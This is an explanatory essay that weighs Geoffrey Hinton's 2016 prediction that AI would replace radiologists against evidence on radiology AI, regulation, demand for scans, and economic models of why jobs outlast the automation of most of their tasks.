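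### What Hinton said

In 2016, at a Toronto conference that Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He reasoned that a machine would get far more experience than any doctor.

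The economist Gans was there and recalls that the two other AI researchers on stage did not object. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his recommendation to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the recommendation depended on many things outside it. The recommendation also assumed that hospitals would soon want far fewer radiologists, which Hinton did not spell out.

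Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar prediction to Hinton's in September 2016, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists. A year later Emanuel, an oncologist and health policy commentator, went further, saying radiologists would soon be out of work, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*.

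Gans and two co-authors were more careful in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018). They expected people to keep five roles in medical imaging for some time: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling the machine when a doctor knows something it doesn't. They left open whether radiologists would fill those roles.

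### The first programs to read mammograms

Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes hospitals' earlier use of computer-aided detection, software from the 1990s that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening. In early trials, radiologists who used it were more accurate than those working alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of the country's mammograms.

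The software did not work nearly as well in ordinary clinics. Researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics in three states. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer than before. In 2018, Medicare stopped paying extra for its use.

A 2004 experiment suggests one reason. Twenty screening specialists read a set of mammograms with the software's prompts and found barely half of the cancers, while another group read the same films without prompts and found 68 percent. The difference was greatest for cancers the software had missed. Many readers had apparently taken the lack of a mark to mean the film was clean, an effect that testing the software alone could not have revealed.

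### How well software reads now

CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 700 radiology models. Most detect a single finding in a single type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover a modest part of a day's work. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but a minority of the scans. But coverage is widening, and one newer product checks for seven acute abdominal conditions at once, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*.

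Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model reads scans from a hospital that did not supply its training data. The new hospital may have different scanners or record its findings differently. Among models from 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested on data from only one hospital. Developers also tend to leave out blurred images and disputed diagnoses, which removes many of the cases doctors find hard. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

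The best evidence in favour of the software comes from breast screening. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women at random, between April 2021 and December 2022, either to that routine or to screening with AI support. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. The software also marked suspicious areas for the readers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results:

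| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support did not make them much more common. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, was below the preset limit of 1.20, so the trial met its aim. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the 12 percent reduction that many headlines reported could be due to chance.

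Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers. The published rates imply about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93), so some of the 76 additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have been found later or done no harm.

The trial also cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Since the baseline was two readings per woman, this means about 88 percent of the mammograms went to a single reader. The saving could not exceed half, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, the same rule would save no readings. MASAI is strong evidence that software can replace the second reader, but it did not test software on its own.

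Newer systems try to cover the whole image, combining vision and language models to draft the report that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. For *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, Palmer (2026) interviewed the Stanford radiologist Amy Hong, who has evaluated more than ten such models. Hong finds that they vary a lot but are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and that they still sometimes report things that aren't there.

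A system that drafts reports covering many findings needs a very low false-alarm rate for each. Suppose it checks a normal scan for 100 conditions and is wrong about each 1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A radiologist would have to correct most of the drafts for healthy patients.

In June 2026 none of these drafting systems had FDA authorisation, although some practices were using them in research studies. Three have received the agency's "breakthrough" designation, most recently one from Harrison.ai in late November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation brings regular contact with the agency and a faster review, but the company still can't sell the product for clinical use. In September the FDA cleared one of the first chest X-ray products derived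 from a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes it as software for detecting and locating abnormalities.

Hinton's claim about capability therefore gets two timing scores. If "better than radiologists" means better at particular findings in tests, the forecast was on time, since CheXNet met it four years early. If it means better at interpreting whatever scan comes in, the forecast has not yet come true. The five-year deadline has passed, and so has its 30 percent margin, which ended in 2023. The ten-year deadline passed this autumn, but its margin lasts until late 2029. The mechanism was partly right. Experience with huge numbers of images did produce expert performance on common conditions, but rarer ones often have too few labelled scans to learn from.

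### From the order to the report

A scan starts with an order from another doctor. A radiologist may review the order and change the protocol, which sets how the scanner takes the images. A technologist then performs the scan, sometimes under a radiologist's supervision. Next the radiologist reads the images, dictates a report and, when the result is urgent or unclear, discusses it with the doctor who ordered the scan. Radiologists also teach, and some perform procedures such as guiding a needle into a tumour.

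Staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36 percent of their time directly interpreting images, according to a 2012 study that Mousa cites. Software that took over all of that interpretation would have removed a large part of their work but not the whole role. If nothing else had changed, the hours per scan would have fallen by 36 percent, and scan volumes would have had to rise by 56 percent (1 ÷ 0.64) to keep everyone employed.

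The 36 percent figure does not fit every radiologist. Many now work remotely and rarely talk to patients. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, describes reading 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. Over ten hours, that would allow three or four minutes per study and leave little time for anything else. Fewer radiologists now perform procedures, too. *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that half of American radiologists performed none in 2023, up from a third in 2008. The argument that reading scans is a minor part of the job is weakest for the radiologists whose work most resembles what Hinton had in mind.

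Software can enter this sequence at several points. Before anyone opens the images, a triage program can move a suspected stroke to the top of the worklist. During the reading, a detection program marks possible findings, which the radiologist accepts or rejects. Other tools handle narrower tasks. One at the Mayo Clinic saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*. Chang's company sells software that writes a report's conclusions from its findings, which the company says saves close to an hour per shift.

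Detection tools don't always save time. If a condition were present in 1 percent of scans, a program that caught 90 percent of the cases and correctly cleared 90 percent of the other scans would give 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones in 1,000 scans. A radiologist would have to examine all 108. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage programs can slow radiologists down for this reason. Programs that draft reports change the job more, because the radiologist then edits a text instead of writing one. Translators made the same change when they took up post-editing. Editing saves radiologists time only if checking the draft is much quicker than writing the report.

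### Who may sign the report

Even very accurate software can't replace radiologists unless hospitals are allowed to use it without them. If a tool only assists a physician, who still reads the scan and signs the report, the FDA requires the company selling it to show that it performs as well as products already on the market. For an autonomous tool, the company must also show that the software will reject any scan it can't read reliably, such as a blurred one or one from an unusual machine. Retrained models need new approval, so the products on sale tend to lag behind the best models.

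IDx-DR, one of the few autonomous tools with FDA clearance, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It may be used only on adults without an earlier diagnosis, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Its maker covers the clinic's losses from software errors if the clinic follows these conditions.

Radiology departments can rarely get that kind of protection. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and Mousa reports that standard insurance contracts now often exclude any diagnosis that software makes without a physician's review. Insurers reasonably fear that a single defect could harm many patients at once.

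Payment is another obstacle. Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let software do the final read would save the radiologist's salary but lose the fee. According to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), the data company MedScout concluded in November that payment determines which imaging tools become widely used. It also found that hospitals are buying AI to add capacity rather than to replace radiologists.

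As a result, use has been patchy. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used any AI in their practice, and a 2025 survey in which only 19 percent of those piloting or deploying it reported a high degree of success.

### More radiologists and many more scans

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff in Rochester, Minnesota, grew by 55 percent between 2016 and 2025, to 400. Mayo is famous and attracts patients from all over the country, so its growth is a poor guide to staffing at other hospitals.

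Other signs point to strong demand. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Mousa puts the rise over the preceding decade at more than 48 percent, but consumer prices rose by about a third in that time, so the real gain was closer to a tenth.

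The number of scans grew faster than the number of radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology "case loads" rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. That could mean all scans or scans per radiologist. The identity from the first section (workers needed = output × hours per unit ÷ hours per worker) gives a rough answer either way. If the headcount grew evenly, it rose by about 7 percent in those seven years. Assuming that radiologists' hours stayed the same:

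| 2018 to early 2025 | If total scans rose 25% | If scans per radiologist rose 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Total scans | +25% | +34% |
| Radiologists | +7% | +7% |
| Radiologist hours per scan | −14% | −20% |

If the number of scans had stayed at its 2018 level while the time per scan fell as it did, the country would have needed 14 to 20 percent fewer radiologists. The growth in scans therefore more than accounts for the increase in radiologists.

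The calculation doesn't show how much of the time saving came from AI. Radiologists may have hurried or worked longer, and Chang describes them as burnt out. They also fell behind, with waiting times for readings of outpatient scans more than doubling between 2014 and 2023, according to a study reported in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Hospitals would probably have employed more radiologists if they could have found them.

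Some of the growth in scanning comes from an older population and wider insurance coverage, and some probably comes from faster service. Faster service also increased scanning when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year, and no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

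The implied forecast about jobs scores "not yet" on timing, since demand for radiologists has risen. Its mechanism scores as wrong, because it assumed that accurate reading of scans by software would shrink the workforce and left out scan volume, payment and the rest of the job. Emanuel's 2017 forecast gets the same scores. His 2016 article with Obermeyer predicted that software would displace "much of the work" but set no date. That prediction is harder to fault, because software could do much of the work without reducing the number of radiologists.

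The advice to stop training radiologists would have done harm if medical schools and hospitals had followed it. In the United States, doctors need about five years after medical school to qualify as radiologists, so if no new trainees had started after 2016, the last group would have finished in 2021. By 2026 the country would have been missing five years of graduates, perhaps 5,000 to 6,000 people at recent rates, on top of the present shortage.

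It is too early to judge whether the advice was good for an individual student, because someone who entered medical school in 2016 would be starting work about now and might hope to stay in the job until the 2050s.

### Was Hinton only early?

In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He now expects AI and a radiologist together to interpret most images.

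Two months later, Hinton was more specific in an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He said he had expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, "with radiologists just checking up on them". He thought he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. The interviewer worked out that this meant 2031, but Hinton declined to be held to an exact date.

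This is more plausible than his 2016 forecast, but it is a different forecast. If radiologists will check most images and do everything else they do now, there was little reason to stop training them. Conservatism also explains only part of the delay. Doctors had good reasons to adopt programs slowly, because some lose accuracy at a new hospital or look for only one condition.

People who run hospitals make the strongest case that he was merely early. Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospital system, said in March 2026 that the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulations allowed it. Katz wants software to read mammograms first and radiologists to check the abnormal ones. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* also quotes David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital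 network and said that when its AI clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

Most of these women have no cancer to miss, so even a program that cleared everyone without looking would rarely be wrong. The MASAI figures imply about 67 cancers per 10,000 women screened, so that program would make about 67 errors per 10,000. Lubarsky's figure of 3 is still far lower. It is also lower than the rate among Swedish women whose mammograms two radiologists read, who had about 18 interval cancers per 10,000 over two years. But the two figures are comparable only if his counted errors over the same period and in similar women, which seems unlikely. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, Lubarsky later said that people had misrepresented his remark, which was about essentially negative scans in low-risk patients.

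Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied to Katz that letting AI read images alone would immediately lead to patients' deaths. Hospitals pay radiologists' salaries, so both sides have money at stake. Suhail's prediction is also too sweeping, because European regulators already allow AI to read some images alone.

ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is certified in Europe to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and sends the rest to radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, the company reported 99 percent sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors in pilots covering more than 500,000 X-rays.

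In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that clears normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, at least one radiologist still reads every exam that the system does not classify as clearly normal, and the company monitors the system's performance at each site. The company says about 97 percent of screening mammograms are normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. If the software could safely clear half of those, nearly half of all screening exams would need no radiologist.

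This goes further than MASAI, where a person saw every image. It makes Hinton's revised forecast believable for breast screening and plain chest X-rays by the early 2030s, at least in Europe. Both are high-volume exams, and the first question in each is simply whether anything is wrong. Neither certification covers much harder cases, such as a CT scan of a patient who has had several operations.

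### Did the forecast keep students away?

A forecast about a profession can change who enters it. If enough students had believed Hinton, there would have been fewer radiologists and hospitals would have needed them more, which would have helped make his forecast look wrong.

Anecdotes fit this account. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic in 2024 knew "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of replacement may discourage medical students and worsen the shortage. Neither anecdote indicates how many people changed their plans.

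Surveys suggest that many medical students worried about AI's effect on radiology. Gong and colleagues (2019) found that about two-thirds of 322 Canadian medical students expected AI to reduce the demand for radiologists. Of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, a sixth said anxiety about AI had put them off. In a survey of 484 British students by Sit and colleagues (2020), 49 percent said AI made them less likely to consider the field. But students with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. Students also didn't have to act on their answers, and many would never have chosen radiology anyway.

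This probably didn't reduce the number of American radiologists by much. Radiology remains one of the most competitive specialties, so when one applicant drops out, another usually takes the post. The number of posts, which reached a record in 2025, limits the supply. The forecast may have affected who became a radiologist more than how many did. The number of posts might have grown faster if hospitals had ignored the forecast, but there is no good evidence either way.

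The timing also counts against blaming Hinton for the present shortage. The resident in *The New Republic* was a third-year college student when Hinton spoke and was still training eight years later. Students of that age who gave up on radiology in 2016 would only now be reaching the workforce, and waiting times had started to grow before then.

The resident describes colleagues who stayed but intend to take the best-paid job they can find and save hard in case the work disappears. Trainees may also learn less if software takes the easy scans, because people learn to read hard scans by first reading thousands of easy ones. Wu points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) that doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

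A shortage of radiologists also gives hospitals a reason to buy automated systems. Vara cites the shortage in its argument for autonomous screening, and the head of Cognita, which makes one of the report-drafting systems, says the FDA recognises the need for more capacity. If forecasts of obsolescence did drive some students away, they raised the pay of the remaining radiologists for a while and strengthened the case for automating their work.

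## Why a job can outlast most of its tasks

Radiologists kept their jobs after software became able to read many kinds of image, partly because reading images takes only about a third of their time. Hinton treated one task as the whole job, which is probably the most common mistake in forecasts that a job will become obsolete. Economists have several explanations for why employers still need people after machines take over most of a role's tasks, and these also help explain when employers stop needing them.

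### Complements and tacit knowledge

David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the basic argument in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Most work combines several inputs, such as strength with judgement or calculation with persuasion. When a machine makes one input cheap, the others, which economists call complements, usually become more valuable because each hour spent on them produces more. People benefit only if they can do the tasks that remain. An excavator makes a builder who can drive it far more productive, but it tends to lower the pay of a builder whose only skill is with a shovel.

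Autor also explained why so many tasks had stayed with people. A conventional program follows rules a programmer has written, but people often can't state the rules they follow. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and such skill is called tacit knowledge. Most people can crack an egg on the rim of a bowl or write a persuasive paragraph, and a birdwatcher can name a species from a glimpse, but none of them could write instructions complete enough for a computer to follow.

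Autor saw two ways to automate tasks that depend on tacit knowledge. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until written rules are enough, as they do in factories and warehouses. Or they can use machine learning, which finds patterns in examples without anyone having to state the rules. In 2015 researchers disagreed about how far machine learning would go, and some expected it to be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. It has improved considerably since then. Software trained on examples now translates text, identifies birds from photographs and writes persuasive paragraphs. Tacit knowledge explains why many older forecasts failed, but it is no longer a good reason to expect people to keep a task forever. The argument about complements still holds because it requires only that people continue to do some necessary task, whatever the reason.

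### O-ring production

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, had failed. One cheap part destroyed the value of all the others. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a production function after it, meaning a formula that relates inputs to output. In its simplest form:

output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Each *q* is the quality of one task, from 0 for a complete failure to 1 for perfect work. Kremer used the formula to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together and why wages differ so much between countries. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) applies it to firms in which each worker does two tasks and the firm's output is its workers' outputs multiplied together.

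Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, and the product would sell for $1,000 if all ten were done perfectly. Machines do nine of them and a person does the tenth.

| Quality of each machine task | Value if the person works at 0.90 | Value if the person works at 0.95 | Gain from the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $349 | $368 | $19 |
| 0.99 | $822 | $868 | $46 |

The person improves by the same amount in both rows, but the improvement is worth more than twice as much with the better machines. If the person's quality fell from 0.90 to 0.50, the loss would be $155 with the worse machines and $365 with the better ones. An employer therefore has more reason to pay for a careful worker after the machines improve.

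This works only if the values of the tasks multiply together. A gardener who mows well and prunes badly still leaves a mown lawn, so the value of gardening is closer to a sum. In a job like that, a machine that takes over half the work doesn't make the other half more valuable. Many jobs lie in between, and a forecaster has to find out which kind a given job is.

### Where the freed time goes

Kremer's formula treats the quality of the person's work as fixed. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) lets quality depend on the time spent on each task. A worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among the tasks, so when a machine takes one over, the worker spends longer on the rest. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

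Suppose a worker has an eight-hour day and four tasks, and output is the product of the tasks' qualities. When the worker does a task, its quality equals the hours spent on it, so dividing the day evenly gives each task a quality of 2. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 2, which is no better than the worker does with an even split.

| Tasks the machine does | Hours for each remaining task | Output |
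|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2 × 2.67³ ≈ 38 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 64 |
| 4 | none | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 |

Output quadruples from 16 to 64, even though the machine is no better than the person was. If the firm removes the person, output falls back to 16. Gains this large occur only if doubling the time spent on a task doubles the quality of the work. In most jobs extra time helps less and less, so the true gains would be smaller.

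The example also shows why firms may adopt machines in bundles. If each machine cost 23 units of output, buying one would leave the firm with 15 units, less than it had before, while buying two would leave it with 18. The firm would therefore buy two machines or none, so a small fall in price could cause a large, sudden change in a job.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when a role's tasks are complements, the usual measures of exposure overstate how many people will lose work. These measures add up the share of the role's tasks that a technology could perform or assist. They also find that workers' income can rise while machines do only some of the tasks. But higher quality helps preserve jobs only if customers want it. A client may be happy to pay for a lawyer's extra hours on strategy in a large lawsuit but unwilling to pay for extra care over a standard lease.

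### Weak links and the tenfold limit

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in that position might have less legal work to do, so clients would need fewer of them.

Arithmetic puts a limit on both outcomes. If a unit of output takes ten hours of human work and machines do nine of them for nothing, one hour remains. The same worker can then produce at most ten times as much. In general, if machines make a share *a* of the hours *s* times faster, output per worker rises by a factor of

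1 ÷ (1 − *a* + *a* ÷ *s*)

With *a* at 90 percent, a machine that is ten times faster raises output 5.3 times, and an infinitely fast one raises it 10 times. Checking the machine's work would lower that limit to about 6.7 times if each unit took half an hour to check. The formula assumes that the remaining tasks take as long as before.

If people still have to do a tenth of the work in a role, that tenth limits how much machines can speed up the whole process. This is good news for people who fear that machines will soon do everything, but the people in the role would all keep their jobs only if demand grew tenfold.

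In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same idea to the whole economy, treating tasks as weak links in a chain. More of one task can make up for a lack of another only to a small extent, so total output stays finite even if the supply of some tasks is unlimited. If every task but one were unlimited, output would equal the amount of the scarce one. This assumption is milder than Kremer's multiplication in that a poor result in one task doesn't spoil the others. It is stricter in that abundance in one task can raise output only up to a limit, whereas in Kremer's basic formula, with no ceiling on quality, improving one task forever would raise output forever.

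Computers provide some evidence for weak links. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Computing got cheaper faster than firms found uses for more of it. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that people have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as in the early 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

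Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87 percent of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost if machines had improved but never taken over any new tasks. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic", so the exact figure deserves little weight. The general result is plausible, because a faster machine helps less and less once other tasks limit the pace of the work.

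Weak links, the unautomated tasks that limit output, protect human work in general more than they protect any single role. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, while people still decide which matrix to invert. Someone still has a job making that decision, but it doesn't keep the people who used to do the calculations by hand employed unless they can make it too.

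### Rare cases and lost practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a different problem with leftover tasks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with the control rooms of industrial plants. Designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. The operators are left with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, an odd collection of tasks that nobody would have chosen as a job.

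Two of these tasks are watching the system and taking over when it fails. Laboratory studies had found that even motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. If a machine handles nineteen of the twenty faults an operator used to handle each year, the operator gets a twentieth of the practice. The remaining fault is also likely to be unusual, since the designers would have automated the common kinds first.

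Bainbridge noticed that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running the process by hand, which their successors would never have done. She suggested simulators and regular periods of manual control, and concluded that the most successful systems, which least often need a person to step in, might need the most spending on training. This gives employers a reason to keep skilled people, but also a reason to automate the remaining cases if they can, because an operator who rarely has anything to do is expensive and may not cope when needed.

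A recent version of the argument concerns office work. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) of Texas A&M University distinguishes producing a first version of something from judging whether it is right. AI makes first versions easier to produce, so there are more of them to check. If software can check 20 percent of the output and people have time for half of the rest, 60 percent gets checked. If the volume then doubles and the number of checkers stays the same, only 40 percent gets checked, so good checkers become scarcer relative to the work.

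People, including translators and radiologists, learn to judge work by doing it. In Gan's model, a firm that stops hiring beginners has no shortage of senior people at first, because today's seniors started years ago. The shortage comes later, when the missing beginners would have become senior. Gan describes this as an untested prediction, and a test for early effects on young workers found none. Employment grew more slowly in office jobs that involve a lot of work producing first versions, but this had been true since 2012 and the pattern did not change after 2022, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

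### Which tasks remain

A count of the remaining tasks doesn't show what the job will pay or how many people will do it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two American occupations in which computers took over much of the routine work:

| | Employment in 1980 | Employment in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
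| Stock and inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over simple bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them the problems that require training. Fewer people could do the job, and it paid more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder parts, such as pricing and keeping inventories, and left counting and stocking shelves. More people could do that, so employment nearly tripled while pay fell.

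To see whether this pattern was general, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They matched tasks by meaning, using a language model's numerical representations of the descriptions, and classed each task as kept, removed or added. They then used the vocabulary in each description to measure how much expertise the task required. They counted a word as expert if it was rare and appeared mostly in one subject. "Luminance", for example, is almost a thousand times rarer than "color".

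When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a large change, its pay rose by about 18 percent. A rise one-tenth as large was associated with about 5 percent less employment over a decade. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained 10 percent more tasks had about 14 percent more employment and slightly higher pay.

The vocabulary measure has faults. It rated "mop" as an expert word until Autor and Thompson corrected for words that schoolchildren know, and it still underrates managers because their task descriptions are vague. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that employers may have needed only a limited amount of accounting, in which case higher productivity would have reduced the number of accounting clerks regardless of how the required expertise changed. The rise in clerks' pay alone can't rule out this explanation.

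In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), Autor gave two more examples. Proofreaders lost simple tasks, such as laying the proof and the copy side by side, and their number fell while their pay rose. Taxi drivers no longer needed to know the best routes, and their number rose by 249 percent between 2000 and 2020 while their pay stagnated. Ride-hailing apps brought in many new passengers, so easier entry to the job explains only part of the increase.

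Given these results, a "safe" occupation could mean one that keeps its jobs or one that keeps its pay. An experienced accounting clerk who could handle the harder work did well although the occupation shrank, while an inventory clerk with the same experience fell behind in pay although the occupation grew. A 1980 forecast that computers would reduce the number of inventory clerks would have been wrong, but a clerk who expected the growth in jobs to bring good pay would have been disappointed.

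### When too little is left

A task left after automation may be necessary but take too few hours to preserve much of a role. It may also pay too little to attract anyone with the old training, a common complaint about post-editing machine translation.

In Autor and Thompson's model, employment in an occupation first rises when machines take over its last expert task, because anyone can now do the remaining work. Employment then slowly shrinks as productivity grows faster in other occupations. A headcount taken during the rise would make the occupation look secure even though it would later decline.

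Employers can also move a remaining task to another role. Gans imagines a hospital where AI reads the images. The hospital could have its remaining radiologists monitor the software, or it could hire a specialist to do that and leave the radiologists to advise other doctors. Autor and Thompson assume that the tasks left in an occupation stay there. That is reasonable when one person has to do them together, but not when a nurse or a manager can do the last one in a few minutes a day.

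Employers sometimes give a machine a task that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the time and effort of handing work back and forth. Suppose AI handles the first two and last two steps of an insurance claim. A person can do the middle step in 6 minutes, while the AI's errors on it are equivalent to losing 8 minutes. The person is the better choice for that step alone, but if they need another 3 minutes to read the file, the total is 9 and the firm does better to let the AI do all five steps. The paper finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. A human task surrounded by automated ones is therefore less secure than comparing the person with the machine on that task would suggest.

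### The last task

All the arguments from complements depend on people still doing at least one necessary task. Once a machine can do that task too, the job is no longer protected, though the worker's value may have been rising until shortly before.

In the four-task example, machines now do three tasks at quality *m*, and the worker spends the whole day on the fourth at quality 8. Output is 8*m*³ with the worker and *m*⁴ if a machine also does the fourth task.

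| Machine quality | Output with the worker | Output without | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| 6 | 1,728 | 1,296 | 432 |
| 7 | 2,744 | 2,401 | 343 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

The last column is the most the firm would pay the worker. It grows ninefold as the machines improve from 2 to 6, then falls to nothing by 8. Better machines help this worker throughout the first three rows, which give no sign that a little more improvement will reverse the gain. Real firms differ and buy machines at different times, so a whole occupation would decline over years rather than all at once. Even so, high and rising pay is weak evidence that a role is safe.

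Jones and Tonetti find a similar pattern when they simulate the whole economy. If automation continues at its historical pace, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates without limit around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti call these simulations speculative, and the dates depend heavily on the assumed pace of automation.

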